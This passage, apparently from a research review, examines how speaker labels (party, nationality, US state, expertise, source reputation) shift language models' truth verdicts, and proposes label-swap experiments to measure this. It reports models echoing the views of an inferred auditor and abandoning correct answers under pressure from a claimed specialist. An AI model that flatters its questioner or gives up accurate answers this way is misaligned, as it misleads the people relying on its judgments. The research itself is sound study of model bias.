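| Gemini | 60.3 | 63.3 | 44.9 | 48.0 |

With a party label, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 rated more statements from both parties as true, by 11 to 14 points. The increase was about three points larger for Democrats with GPT-4 and slightly larger for Republicans with GPT-3.5, while Gemini treated the parties alike. These differences are inconsistent in direction and small enough to be mostly noise. GPT-3.5's accuracy fell further on Republicans' statements largely because more of those statements were false, so rating more of them true produced more errors.

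It isn't clear why either party's label should make a model more likely to judge a statement true. Naming the speaker had an even larger effect on GPT-4, so perhaps any attribution makes a statement look more like a quotation from a news report and less like an anonymous rumour. A test that compared only labelled Democrats with labelled Republicans would have missed the effect of having a label at all, which appears only in comparison with the blind condition.

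The fourth model, Llama 2 70B, mostly stopped answering when the party was included. It answered 73% of the statements when they appeared alone, 53% with the speaker, 15% with both the speaker and the party, and less than 4% with the party alone. Jeoung and colleagues point out that the party label raised its accuracy on Democrats' statements from 48.2% to 73.9% and lowered it on Republicans' from 60.2% to 57.1%. But the 73.9% comes from about 23 answers, 17 of them correct, while the baseline comes from over a thousand. The 23 statements it answered may have been unusually easy.

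Another limitation is that Jeoung and colleagues always added the speaker's real party, so each label appeared with only one party's statements. The real party can also supply context that a claim lacks. The models are all several generations old.

### "Proud Democrat" and "Proud Republican"

AlDahoul and Zaki included a party label in the randomised profiles they used to study job status. For 552 politically neutral claims, the poster's bio included "Proud Democrat", "Proud Republican" or nothing about party. A model might doubt a Republican's criticism of a Republican policy just because it seems out of character, and using neutral claims avoids this problem. But the result may not carry over to political claims, where people worry most about partisan bias.

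Training shifted Llama-3.1 70B's verdicts against "Proud Republican" posts relative to "Proud Democrat" ones by 0.021 probit, and Tülu-3 70B's by 0.064. It shifted OLMo-2 32B's verdicts the other way, by 0.024. Near even odds, these shifts are roughly 0.8, 2.5 and 1 percentage points. The Tülu shift is three times as large as the change in that model's job gap, but AlDahoul and Zaki treat the party results as secondary and report no margins of error for them. The figures measure the change from the base model to the finished one, so a model whose verdicts shifted against Republicans could still be harsher on Democrats overall, if the base model was harsher on Democrats by more than the shift.

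AlDahoul and Zaki suggest that the direction of the effect depends on the base model and not on the post-training recipe, the reverse of their finding for jobs. The two models built on Llama shifted in the same direction, while OLMo-2, which has a different base but much the same recipe as Tülu, shifted the opposite way. This is weak evidence, because with only three models the same pattern would appear one time in four if each model's direction were decided by a coin toss.

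In three model families, posts with the Democratic label also received less doubt than posts with no party label. AlDahoul and Zaki think the models may be reacting to posters disclosing anything about themselves. That would fit the extra trust that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 gave both parties in the older experiment. Giving some posters a label such as "Proud gardener", which is personal but not political, would test this.

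Zhanar Lamasheva's audit of partisan bias on LIAR, posted to GitHub in October 2026, has a more suitable design because it swaps the party labels. AlDahoul and Zaki cite it among audits in which party can shift models' judgments, but give no figures from it. The other party study they cite examines how models label statements from party manifestos, and those labels aren't truth verdicts.

Partisan bias could also come from a claim's wording. In *PolBiX*, Jakob, Harbecke and colleagues replaced words in German claims with gentler or harsher ones, making pairs that state the same fact with different political connotations. They then asked six models whether each version was true. The pairs leave out the speaker, so this test complements a label swap, and a model could pass one and fail the other.

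### Grok, Perplexity and posts by Republicans

In *@Grok Is This True?*, Renault, Mosleh and Rand studied 1.67 million requests for verdicts on real posts. These requests made up 7.6% of all interactions with the two chatbots on X, Grok and Perplexity, and most were about politics, economics and current events. Republicans were 59% more likely than Democrats to use Grok, while Democrats were 16% more likely to use Perplexity, according to a summary Rand posted online. But users from both parties asked more often about posts by Republicans, who were about twice as likely as Democrats to have their posts queried.

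Both chatbots also rated posts from Republican-leaning accounts as inaccurate more often. This is unlikely to be a quirk of one model, because the two often disagreed. Their ratings of the same post matched 52.6% of the time, and in 13.6% of cases one rated the post true and the other false. They could still share a bias if both learned it from similar text or relied on the same websites.

The finding has two quite different explanations. Republicans' posts in the sample may have contained more falsehoods, or the chatbots may have doubted posts because Republicans wrote them. A hypothetical example shows why data from X can't separate the two. Suppose a model's rate of "inaccurate" verdicts would be as follows if one could change the apparent author of each post:

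| | Shown with a Republican author | Shown with a Democratic author |
|---|---|---|
| Posts that Republicans wrote | 50% | 46% |
| Posts that Democrats wrote | 39% | 35% |

On X, only the 50% and 35% figures are visible, and they differ by 15 points. The posts themselves account for 11 of those points and the label for 4, but the visible figures would be the same if the label had no effect or accounted for the whole difference. A larger sample of real posts wouldn't separate the two effects, because the other two cells would still be empty.

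The posts that users queried also aren't a random sample of what each party writes. In Wack and Warren's study of Grok, a language model classed 24.4% of the queries as rhetorical or as containing no question. Some users tag Grok to mock the poster. If they did this more often under absurd Republican posts than under absurd Democratic ones, the chatbots would rate the queried Republican posts less accurate even if the two parties were equally honest and the poster's party didn't affect the ratings.

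The person asking may also affect the answer. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) describes a test in which models answered survey questions for people who introduced themselves as anything from a progressive Democrat to a conservative Republican. Every model's answers moved toward the Republican side as the introductions became more Republican, and a Republican introduction had a larger effect than a Democratic one. The test used opinion questions, but if truth verdicts shifted similarly, the difference between Grok's and Perplexity's users could affect the two systems' ratings.

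### What a label swap would add

In a label swap, an experimenter would take posts from both parties and show each one with a Republican author, a Democratic author and, as a blind condition, no author.

*In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (2026) reports an experiment in which models chose among news articles from AllSides, a website that sets left, centre and right-leaning coverage of an event side by side. The models saw the articles with their real sources, with the sources hidden, and with the source labels swapped. They chose right-leaning stories less often even when the sources were hidden, and showing the sources made the imbalance larger. Swapping the labels noticeably changed which stories they selected. The experiment separated the influence of an article from that of its label, although it tested article selection rather than truth judgments, and news outlets rather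 than individual speakers.

The PolitiFact test by Jeoung and colleagues separates the party label's effect on truth verdicts from the effect of the statements themselves, though more roughly. With no speaker or party shown, GPT-4 called 31.8% of Democrats' statements true and 20.4% of Republicans', a gap of 11.4 points. Adding the party widened the gap to 14.3 points. For GPT-3.5, the gap narrowed from 8.6 to 7.1 points, and for Gemini it stayed at about 15. Most of the gap was therefore present without a label, and that unlabeled gap was smaller than the almost 18-point gap in PolitiFact's own ratings.

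This makes it plausible that most of the difference on X also comes from the posts, not the authors' names. However, the blind condition in that test may not have been fully blind. The statements are public and several years old, so a model might have recognised the speakers, and the wording might have revealed their party. PolitiFact's selection of statements also affects the size of the gap.

Many X accounts are too well known for a label swap. A model shown one of Donald Trump's posts under a Democratic senator's name may detect the mismatch or have memorized the original. Private individuals' accounts would work better. The experimenter would replace the account name and bio but leave the post unchanged, and would exclude posts whose meaning depends on the author. The test would also need a positive control, such as an account with two earlier false posts.

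The experimenter would also have to test the version of Grok that replies publicly on X. On a sample of 100 posts, those replies agreed with professional fact-checkers about 55% of the time, according to Rand, while Grok-4 agreed 64% of the time when the researchers accessed it directly. A label swap run through direct access might therefore not reflect the verdicts that people see on X.

### Do Republicans post more false claims?

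The chatbots' ratings would be easier to interpret if other evidence established how often each party's posts are false. The best such evidence comes from Community Notes, which contributors propose and X displays only if a diverse group of users rates them helpful. Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2025), in *Republicans are flagged more often than Democrats for sharing misinformation*, report that 2.3 times as many posts by Republicans as by Democrats received notes that X displayed, and conclude that this isn't just because one party has more users on X. Their data cover 218,382 notes on English-language posts from January 2023 to June 2024, according to a press release on the study, *New study finds Republicans flagged for posting misleading tweets twice as often* (2025). Republicans wrote 81% of the flagged posts about health and 63% of those about the economy.

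That ratio depends partly on whose posts contributors choose to write notes about. *Algorithmic resolution of crowd-sourced moderation on X in polarized settings across countries* (2025) cites a finding by Allen and colleagues that American crowd raters are more likely to challenge posts by their political opponents. If more contributors were Democrats than Republicans, Republicans' posts would attract more proposed notes, and so have more chances of getting a helpful one, even if both parties were equally accurate.

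The share of proposed notes that succeed is therefore more informative. Raters found 10.4% of the notes on Republicans' posts helpful, compared with 6.8% of those on Democrats' posts, according to Indicator, a publication that covers online deception. If contributors were flagging Republicans on weaker grounds, one would expect raters to reject more of the notes on Republicans' posts. After the researchers controlled for topic and for the account's verified status, number of followers and how much it posts, a note on a Republican's post still had a 64% better chance of success.

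This is fairly strong evidence that partisan flagging doesn't explain the whole difference. It isn't proof, because the raters could see who wrote each post. Requiring broad agreement should limit simple partisanship, but it can't remove a prejudice that both camps share. We also can't tell from a higher success rate for notes what fraction of all posts is false, because nobody proposes notes for most posts.

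People on both sides of the argument cite professional fact-checks. The Daily Signal, a conservative news site, counted 68 PolitiFact ratings of Republicans and 23 of Democrats in the first five months of 2025. It found that 85% of the Republicans' ratings and 39% of the Democrats' were Mostly False or worse, and regards this as evidence that PolitiFact is partisan in both whom it checks and how it rates them. Republicans held the White House and both houses of Congress at the time, and PolitiFact openly checks the party in power more often, so the 68 to 23 split isn't surprising. But being in power doesn't explain the gap between 85% and 39%.

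As with PolitiFact's archive as a whole, the counts can't show whether Republican politicians made more false claims or the staff chose only their most dubious ones to check. SynoSys' *Do Community Notes have a party preference?* argues that closer scrutiny of right-wing politicians may reflect a real asymmetry, citing research that links disinformation with right-wing and populist attitudes. Much of that research relies on fact-checkers' verdicts or lists of untrustworthy websites, so it doesn't fully answer critics who distrust the people making those judgments.

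The Community Notes result is harder for those critics to dismiss, because neither journalists nor academics decided which notes were helpful. Given this result and the blind verdicts on PolitiFact statements, the most likely main reason for the chatbots' ratings is a real difference between the posts. The evidence is also compatible with the party label having an additional effect of a few points or no effect.

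### How party affects human raters

A bias in a model matters less if the people who would otherwise do the job have a larger one, and there is good evidence that people respond to party labels. *Epistemic Constitutionalism* (2026) describes an experiment by Hanel and colleagues (2018), who showed Democrats and Republicans aphorisms with no divisive content. People agreed more with an aphorism when they thought it came from a politician in their own party, and less when they thought it came from one in the other party. This is a proper label swap, but it measures agreement rather than judgments of truth, and an aphorism usually has no truth value that a fact-checker could establish.

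Klunin asked people in Slovakia how often politicians make false claims and compared their answers with the records of a fact-checking organisation, Demagog.SK. On average, people overestimated how often politicians made false claims, and they were especially harsh on the politician they trusted least. Klunin found no sign that they were too generous to politicians on their own side. An estimate of a politician's overall honesty is not a verdict on a particular claim, but someone who overestimates how often a politician makes false claims would probably start with too much doubt about each one.

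For the thesis *In Crowd Veritas*, Soprano (2023) collected thousands of truth judgments from crowd workers, people paid to do short online tasks. The workers had no expert training, but their judgments often agreed with experts' verdicts. Soprano also hypothesizes that workers' feelings about a speaker influence how true they think a statement is. If so, a politically mixed crowd might do better than its individual members, because some of their biases would cancel out.

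People also respond to the identity of the fact-checker. *@Grok Is This True?* describes an experiment with 1,592 Americans in which fact-checks by language models made participants' beliefs more accurate. But when participants knew that a fact-check came from Grok, their reactions depended on their party, which did not happen with Perplexity.

Nahar, Tripto and colleagues (2026), in *Label Over Logic?*, compared humans and models under the same labels, which concerned AI authorship rather than party. They asked 505 people to rate the logical accuracy of news comments, half of which contained a logical fallacy, on a five-point scale. Depending on the group, participants read that a human, an AI or some combination of the two had written the comments. The fallacious comments averaged 2.40 with no label and 3.35 when labelled as written by a human. The sound comments got similar ratings under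 every label.

GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 rated the same comments, and their ratings changed little with the label. No difference between two labels was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Models' ratings may change more with party labels, since their training data contains far more about what Democrats and Republicans are supposed to be like than about comments written with AI assistance. Nahar and colleagues also chose relatively neutral topics and screened out politically charged comments, where a party label would be most likely to matter.

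## Nationality and US state

The best-known experiment on a speaker's nationality measures agreement, not truth verdicts. In *Source framing triggers systematic bias in large language models*, Germani and Spitale (2025) asked four models how much they agreed with statements on politics and health, and changed only the supposed author. Agreement fell when the supposed author was "a person from China", most of all in a Chinese model. But a model can disagree with a statement without judging it false, so the result may not apply to fact-checking. There seems to be no comparable experiment on a speaker's US state, which LIAR also records.

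### Ten versions of the same prompt

Germani and Spitale, of the University of Zurich (UZH), had the models write the statements themselves. They asked OpenAI's o3-mini, DeepSeek Reasoner, xAI's Grok 2 and France's Mistral for a paragraph on the right position to hold on each of 24 topics, from masks in a pandemic to the war in Gaza. Each model wrote 50 paragraphs per topic, for a total of 4,800 statements.

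All four models then rated every statement under ten conditions. One condition gave no author. Four attributed the statement to a person, either with no country given or from China, France or the United States. The other five attributed it to an unspecified language model or to one of the four models in the study, whose country was also given. This produced 192,000 ratings from 0 (complete disagreement) to 1 (complete agreement), each with a short explanation.

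The results for individual models below come from the preprint, *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, which gives the same numbers of statements, topics and ratings as the journal's abstract. In the blind condition, average agreement was above 90% whichever models wrote and rated the statements. The models were rating positions that they or similar models had just recommended, which makes the high agreement less impressive. DeepSeek's blind agreement with Grok 2's statements on Taiwan's sovereignty averaged only 56%, although UZH's press release on the published study, *AI Evaluates Texts Without Bias – Until Source Is Revealed*, describes agreement as high across all topics.

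With "a person from China" as the author, DeepSeek's agreement fell 6.18 percentage points over the whole set and 24.43 points on international relations, compared with the blind condition. On international relations, Grok 2's agreement fell 14.22 points, Mistral's 4.51 and o3-mini's 2.64.

DeepSeek's overall figure depends heavily on two topics. The international relations group consists of Taiwan, Ukraine and Gaza. DeepSeek's agreement fell by 23.19 points on Ukraine and rose by 1.17 on Gaza, so to give an average fall of 24.43 it must have fallen by about 51 points on Taiwan, from roughly 79% to 28%. Taiwan and Ukraine together account for half of the 6.18-point fall across all 24 topics. (UZH mentions falls of "up to 75 percent" on topics like Taiwan, which probably describes some of the statements and not the average.)

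Mistral's fall was not statistically significant, although o3-mini's smaller one was, probably because Germani and Spitale's test compares the ranks of the ratings, not their averages. If Mistral's rating fell by 90 points on 30 of the 600 statements about international relations and stayed the same on the rest, the average would fall by 4.5 points but the ranks would hardly change. A slight fall on nearly every statement would change the ranks a lot but the average very little. Mistral's ratings may therefore have fallen sharply on a few statements, and the non-significant result is weak evidence that nationality had no effect on them.

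The test also treats the blind and attributed ratings as if they came from unrelated statements, which wastes the main advantage of using the same statements in both conditions. But it also overstates the significance of the results, because fifty paragraphs by one model on one topic are bound to resemble one another. The study is therefore closer to a test of 24 topics than of 4,800 independent statements. The large effects on the topics of Taiwan and Ukraine are hard to dismiss, but we can infer little from them about topics that Germani and Spitale didn't include.

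### Did the models judge the claim or the speaker?

In one of the study's examples, Grok 2 wrote a paragraph in favour of recognising Taiwan as an independent state. DeepSeek rated its agreement with the paragraph at 85% when told the author was "a person" and at 0% when told the author was "a person from China". Germani and Spitale give several similar examples.

| Model giving the rating | Position taken in the statement | "A person" | With a nationality |
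|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Taiwan is an independent state | 85% | 0% (China) |
| DeepSeek | Russia is in the wrong in Ukraine | 95% | 15% (China) |
| DeepSeek | The media should be free of state control | 95% | 20% (China) |
| Grok 2 | Everyone should have publicly funded healthcare | 95% | 0% (United States) |

The explanations for the low ratings have little to do with the merits of the positions. DeepSeek's explanation for the Taiwan statement was that a Chinese person would be expected to support the One-China principle, under which Taiwan is part of China. Grok 2's explanation for the healthcare statement was that it didn't match the American system. Both seem to address whether the statement is typical of someone from that country.

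Germani and Spitale suggest that the models infer the view expected of a person from the stated country and use it as the standard for the rating. They don't think the pattern reflects explicit xenophobia, though they can't rule out that developers' training rewarded models for echoing official positions.

The Gaza ratings support their interpretation. DeepSeek agreed slightly more with statements on Gaza when the author was Chinese (+1.17 points) and slightly less when the author was American (−1.47). Mistral did the same (+0.9 and −1.78). If the models were generally hostile to Chinese authors, the ratings for those authors would have fallen here too. The expected-view account predicts this pattern if the statements were closer to Beijing's position on Gaza than to Washington's, although the effects are tiny. DeepSeek also penalised Chinese authors on media freedom but not on health misinformation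 or social media regulation, and there was no visible penalty on environmental topics.

This explanation doesn't fit all the results equally well. Agreement with Chinese authors also fell on pandemic policies and on public health, a group that includes nutrition, where it is harder to identify an official Chinese view that the statements contradict. Some of the effect could still come from models agreeing less with authors simply because they are Chinese. A model's stated reasons also aren't a reliable record of what caused its rating. Each model rated each statement only once per condition, so the individual examples may partly reflect chance, even if the averages don't.

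Whatever the cause, surprise is a poor reason to reject a claim. Someone in China who publicly supports Taiwan's independence has little to gain by it and possibly a lot to lose. Their statement is therefore better evidence of sincere belief than the same words from a stranger of unknown nationality, just as a senator's admission is more credible when it goes against their own party. One person's statement isn't much evidence about Taiwan's status, but nothing in it justifies going from 85% to 0%.

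The same confusion affects another experiment, in *Geopolitical biases in LLMs* (Salnikov, Korzh and colleagues, 2025), which asked four models which of two countries' views of an event was "correct". The models were given neutral descriptions of 109 historical events along with both views. They could choose either view, call both equally correct, or call both incorrect or misleading. On disputes between the US and China, GPT-4o-mini rejected both views in 7.1% of its answers when each view had the right country label, and in 42.9% when the labels were swapped. For Alibaba's Qwen2.5, the figure rose from zero to 66.7%.

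This apparently large effect of nationality on something close to a truth verdict may instead show that the models detected the swapped labels. A prompt with swapped labels falsely presents the American view as China's, so "misleading" fairly describes both options. There were also only 14 such events, with three answers each.

A better experiment would ask two questions about each statement: whether it is true, and how likely a person from the stated country is to say it. It would also include statements on both sides. If DeepSeek agreed more with a paragraph against Taiwan's independence when the author was described as Chinese, that would support the expected-view account, but if it agreed less, prejudice against Chinese speakers would be the better explanation. The experiment should also include claims that a reference book can settle, such as the year in which Taiwan held its first direct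 presidential election. The speaker's nationality should not change the model's answer about whether these claims are true, even if it changes the answer about how likely the speaker is to make them.

### Origin in true-or-false verdicts

AlDahoul and Zaki asked language models for truth verdicts, and some of their invented bios gave the poster's origin, for example "Indian-born". In every model family, post-training changed the effect of origin by at most 0.018 probit, or about 0.7 percentage points near even odds. They describe this as little change. It is small, but not far below the 0.021 and 0.023 that they counted as real effects for jobs, and they give no margin of error for it.

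Like their party results, the 0.018 figure measures only a change during training, so origin could affect the finished models' verdicts by more than that.

The gap between 0.018 and DeepSeek's 24 points does not show that the two studies disagree. PolitiFact claims are mostly about American politics, including subjects such as Connecticut's slot machines, on which India has no official position. If nationality matters mainly when a statement clashes with the view expected of the speaker, its effect on such claims should be close to zero. The cues also differ, since an Indian-born accountant in Minneapolis may be an American citizen. The effect of nationality on truth verdicts about international disputes, where Germani and Spitale found their largest effects on agreement, remains largely untested.

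### Do models favour their developers' home countries?

Although DeepSeek is a Chinese model, it rated Chinese speakers less generously. Other research finds that models show some favouritism towards their home countries, but it concerns how they judge countries, not people from them.

Bladon and Bent (2026), in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, tested seven model families before and after post-training. They described incidents between two countries, such as one country shooting down another's military aircraft in its airspace, and asked which had acted more justifiably. They repeated the question with the countries' roles swapped. They also asked which had acted *less* justifiably, because a real preference for one country should reverse the answer. The base version of Qwen 2.5 was close to neutral about China. After Alibaba's post-training, it favoured China by odds of about 18 to 1.

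Qwen is by far the clearest case. Six of the seven families moved towards the side associated with their developer's country or region, but seven coin tosses would split at least that unevenly one time in eight. For the three Western families, moving towards the home side meant moving against China, which isn't the same as favouring the United States or France. Mistral's model favoured France only when the prompt was in French. In English, it put just 9% of its probability on the two permitted answers, so its English results are unreliable.

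Chang, Weener and colleagues (2025), in *Do language models favor their home countries?*, asked models for their opinions of world leaders. DeepSeek rated Xi Jinping higher than the other models did, but it rated France's Emmanuel Macron higher still, while Mistral did not particularly favor Macron. In the comparison by Salnikov and colleagues, the Russian model GigaChat-Max chose the American view over the Soviet one 64% of the time. A model's home country evidently does not reliably predict which side it will favor.

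Chang and colleagues also ran a test closer to a truth verdict. They instructed DeepSeek and GPT-4o to hold a given opinion of a leader, from very unfavourable to very favourable, and then asked how far the models agreed with false statements that fact-checkers had already examined, such as the claim that Vladimir Putin had knelt before Xi in Moscow. The more favourable the assigned opinion, the more the models agreed with flattering falsehoods. GPT-4o's agreement with damaging falsehoods changed much less. Part of this must be role-play, since the researchers assigned the opinions. The test also concerns the subject of a claim rather than its speaker, and a model could be biased in favour of Xi without treating a Chinese speaker's claims as more credible.

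A model that favours a government could be harsher on that country's citizens. If post-training teaches a model to treat Beijing's position as the proper one for anyone Chinese, it may rate Chinese dissenters lowest of all. DeepSeek showed something like this when Germani and Spitale gave it two statements supporting Taiwan's independence that Grok 2 had written, and told DeepSeek they were its own. Its agreement fell from 50% in the blind condition to 0%, and it cited the conflict with the One-China policy.

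### The speaker's US state

No published experiment appears to have changed only a speaker's US state and recorded the effect on truth verdicts. LIAR has a field for the state, but Jeoung and colleagues added only the speaker and the party to its statements, and Chalehchaleh and colleagues varied only the speaker's gender. Wang gave the state to a classifier to see whether the field improved accuracy on real speakers, but that test doesn't measure whether the verdict on a statement changes when its speaker is said to be from a different state.

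A speaker's nationality or state may affect a model's verdict, because models associate places with qualities of the people who live there. In *The silicon gaze*, Kerche, Zook and Graham (2026) gave GPT-4o-mini 20.3 million comparisons, such as whether Germany or Brazil has smarter people, and required it to name one place. Among US states, Mississippi ranked as the laziest, with the rest of the South close behind, according to Gizmodo.

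The experiment closest in design comes from China. In *Evaluating Regional Bias in LLMs From Abstract Stereotype to Concrete Social Decision-Making*, Di, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked six recent models to choose between two people who differed only in which of China's 34 provinces and other top-level regions they came from. One task was about whom to trust. In three models, including Claude Sonnet 5, people from one region won every comparison and people from another lost every one.

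Forced choices exaggerate small preferences. A model that rates people from one region very slightly more trustworthy may choose them every time. When Di and colleagues asked the same models to rate each region's people from 1 to 5, trustworthiness varied less between regions than any of the seven other traits tested. A fact-checking model also has a claim to examine, and a slight preference between regions might not affect its verdict when there is real evidence to consider.

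A test for US states would have to separate claims whose meaning depends on the speaker's state from claims where the state only describes the speaker. It could use the same two speakers for both kinds of claim.

| Claim | Correct verdict, speaker from Texas | Correct verdict, speaker from California |
|---|---|---|
| "Our state has no personal income tax" | True | False |
| "Texas has no personal income tax" | True | True |
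| "Florida has no personal income tax" | True | True |

The first claim is a positive control. The second names the state, so any remaining difference comes from the label. The third is about neither state, which helps to distinguish two kinds of label effect. If a model is more likely to judge a Texan's claim true when it concerns Texas taxes but not Florida taxes, it is treating the label as a sign of local knowledge, whereas being less likely to judge it true in both cases is closer to prejudice. Claims about something a resident might have witnessed, such as a flood on Main Street, belong in a separate group because the speaker's state can be legitimate evidence for them.

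The speakers should be invented private individuals, since a model may know where a real politician lives. Each claim should also be tested without information about the speaker, unless its meaning depends on the speaker's state. Another version should add an irrelevant detail, such as the speaker's star sign, to measure how much verdicts vary when nothing relevant has changed.

Choosing which states to compare is harder, because fifty states make 1,225 pairs, and about 60 of these would pass the usual significance threshold by luck alone. It would be better to choose one or two comparisons in advance, such as Southern states against the rest, given the results of Kerche and colleagues' audit. A state's name is also a hint about party, race and income. If Mississippians got more "False" verdicts than people from Massachusetts, but the gap disappeared when every bio also said "Proud Republican",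 the model was probably using the state as a proxy for party.

Such a test needn't be large. Suppose 4% of verdicts flip by chance, about the rate at which the Claude models changed their answers when AlDahoul and Zaki repeated their prompts. With 1,800 claims, that would be 72 flips, and the number in each direction would typically differ by eight or nine. A difference of 17 would stand out, so one run could detect a directional effect of about one percentage point. Where a model provides probabilities, they could reveal smaller effects.

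A first estimate of the effect of a speaker's state might not need new prompts. AlDahoul and Zaki placed their posters in various cities, including Columbus and Minneapolis, but reported no results by city. They plan to release the score for every prompt. If they assigned the cities at random, anyone could use those scores to check whether models rate a claim from Ohio as less credible than the same claim from Minnesota.

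## Expertise, prestige and track record

Expertise and past accuracy can be good evidence, so a model isn't necessarily wrong to change its verdict because of them, though it usually is wrong to do so because of party or home state. A model that ignored every speaker cue would give a toxicologist's warning about a drug no more weight than a stranger's. The verdict should change by about as much as the speaker's reliability justifies, and hardly at all when direct evidence already settles the claim.

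In most of the relevant experiments, a model answers a question or makes an estimate after learning what a source thinks. This is close to giving a truth verdict on the source's statement, but not quite the same task.

### Deference to experts

Bajaj and Tiganj (2026), in *Who Do LLMs Trust?*, gave four models yes/no questions along with other people's supposed answers, for example that nine domain experts had all answered "no". The label was "friends", "experts" or other language models, and the supposed answer was right about half the time whatever the label. When nine experts gave the wrong answer, the models did too on 36.5% of reading-comprehension questions and 39.0% of questions that needed several steps of reasoning. When nine language models gave the wrong answer, the figures were only 16.0% and 15.5%, and friends had about as little influence. With no one else's answer in view,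 the models already got about 11% of the reading questions wrong. (A third set of questions asked for moral judgments, which aren't truth verdicts.)

This deference can be reasonable even though it looks blind, because someone who is 90% sure of an answer should usually defer on learning that nine experts disagree. If each expert is right 80% of the time and they judge independently, their agreement favours their answer by 4⁹, or about 262,000 to 1. The models had no information showing that the experimenters had invented the experts' answers, so on these assumptions they should have deferred more on the reasoning questions.

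The results on the reading questions are more worrying. Each question came with a passage that should have left an expert little to add, yet the experts had almost as much influence as they did elsewhere. Some passages didn't quite settle the question, though. For example, a question about whether the Central Bank of India is nationalised came with a sentence about Burma nationalising the bank's operations there.

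Mammen, Joswin and Venkitachalam (2026), in *Who Endorsed It?*, tested whether models distinguish between ranks of expertise. They added one line to exam questions, naming a type of person and the answer that person favoured. Without this line, a small DeepSeek-R1 model scored 54.3% on one set of medical questions. The table shows by how many percentage points adding the line changed the model's accuracy.

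| Endorser | Endorses the right answer | Endorses a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| First-year medical student | −12.7 | −1.9 |
| Third-year medical student | −4.9 | −3.3 |
| Chief medical resident | +11.6 | −9.3 |
| Board-certified physician | +38.1 | −35.6 |

It is sensible for a physician's opinion to sway the model more than a student's, since physicians know more medicine, but the size of the effect is harder to defend. Accuracy rose to 92.4% when the physician was right and fell to 18.7% when the physician was wrong, so the model had largely adopted the physician's answer in place of its own. A first-year student's support for the right answer apparently made the model less likely to choose it, although Mammen and colleagues describe that change as near zero in their text.

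They report a similar gradient across 11 models, including four built for step-by-step reasoning. But they read each answer directly from the probabilities of the answer letters, so the reasoning models couldn't reason before answering. Those models might defer less if they worked through the question first.

### The same objection with and without a title

A stronger test keeps the disagreement fixed and changes only who disagrees. In *When Expert Disagreement Hurts*, Tang and Lin (2026) asked five models 1,989 yes/no questions in medicine, science and law, each with an excerpt meant to settle the answer. They then told the model that another assistant, in one version a specialist in the field, had given the opposite answer. In a control version, they only asked the model to reconsider.

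GPT-4o-mini abandoned 2.8% of its correct answers when asked to reconsider, 10.0% when an anonymous assistant disagreed and 16.9% when a specialist did. It also corrected more of its mistakes when the specialist disagreed, 28.2% instead of 21.6%, but it had far fewer mistakes to correct. Suppose a model has 90 right answers and 10 wrong ones. If it abandons a tenth of the right ones, it loses nine, so it must correct nine of its ten mistakes to break even. In general, revision raises accuracy only if

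share of wrong answers corrected / share of right answers abandoned > a / (1 − a)

where a is the model's initial accuracy. None of the five models met this condition when the specialist disagreed, and their accuracy fell by 1.9 to 16.1 points.

Listening to real specialists would cause smaller losses than these. The source always contradicted the model, so it was wrong whenever the model was right, which was more than 80% of the time. A real specialist would usually agree with a correct answer.

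The effect of the specialist label itself is better evidence. When both sources gave the same two-sentence argument, the label raised the reversal rate by 4.8 points for GPT-4o-mini, 5.6 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.4 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. For four newer models, including GPT-5.6-terra and Claude Opus 4.8, the average increase was 2.0 points. Such modest responses to a specialist may be reasonable.

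An apparent counter-example is *When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers* (2026), which reports that GPT-4o-mini gave up 26.6% of its correct answers after reading a mistaken draft from a "teammate", 25.0% when the draft came from an "unverified tool" and 28.1% when it had no named source, compared with 1.6% without a draft. The content clearly mattered much more than the label. But the test used only 64 questions, so a five-point effect would amount to about three answers, too few to detect. Ravikiran and Vohra (2026), in *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers*, similarly found that a bare, unverified claim about another source's answer can displace a model's correct answer.

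Tang and Lin also varied how reliable the specialist seemed by adding a remark to its description, either that it might be wrong or that it had answered similar questions correctly in the past. The table gives the percentage of answers each model reversed without a remark, and the change in percentage points with each one.

| Model | Specialist, no remark | Change with "may be wrong" | Change with a good record |
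|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 7.8 | −6.4 | +1.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 7.4 | −5.2 | +0.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 4.6 | −0.2 | +4.4 |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 13.6 | −4.4 | +1.6 |
| Grok 4.5 | 8.0 | −4.0 | +4.0 |

Both remarks moved every model in the right direction. However, the warning had a larger effect than the good record in three of the five models, even though it carries little information, since any specialist may be wrong. Those models may have treated the warning as a hint about which answer the user wanted. Still, models respond to a record when the prompt states it explicitly, as they did to the earlier false posts that AlDahoul and Zaki used as a positive control.

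### Reputations that models have to recall

Outside experiments, a prompt seldom states how reliable a source is. Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026), in *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*, tested whether 13 models take account of the reputations of 132 real news sites. They asked questions with numerical answers, told the model that a named site gave a certain figure, and asked again. The figure ranged from a third of the true value to three times the true value, regardless of the site.

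When two sites make the same claim about the same question, a model should change its answer more for the more reliable one. The models did so 51% to 52% of the time, where chance is 50%. The size of the change correlated more strongly with a site's popularity (0.07) than with its reliability (about 0.03), but both correlations are tiny, so which site made the claim had little effect. Larger and newer models were better at judging the figures, but no better at telling the sites apart.

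Missing information about the sites explains only part of this. When the researchers prompted models to rate each site first, the ratings correlated at 0.41 with independent ones. The size of the models' changes then correlated at 0.46 with their own ratings, but still only at 0.089 with the independent ones. So models have some information about these reputations but rarely use it unless prompted to.

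A weak response is somewhat reasonable here, because a news site's general reliability may be a poor guide to the kind of figure some of the questions asked for, such as Angola's teacher-to-pupil ratio in 1984. The results also concern news sites and may not apply to individual speakers.

### An impossible statistic among four sources

Experts usually sound like experts, and a model may respond only to how a source sounds. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (Pradhan and Goley, 2026) describes an experiment using workplace chats in which four sources gave conflicting estimates and a model then had to give its own. In one scenario, an investment firm wants to know what share of a company's customers stay. A senior partner, a bank and a customer put it at 45% to 48%, but the firm's own analyst says 75%.

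One version of the analyst's message gave only an estimate, and another described a sensible method applied to 2,400 accounts. A third added a plausible 95% confidence interval (the range of values reasonably consistent with the data) of 72% to 78%. A fourth replaced that interval with 74.97% to 75.03%, which would require roughly eight million accounts.

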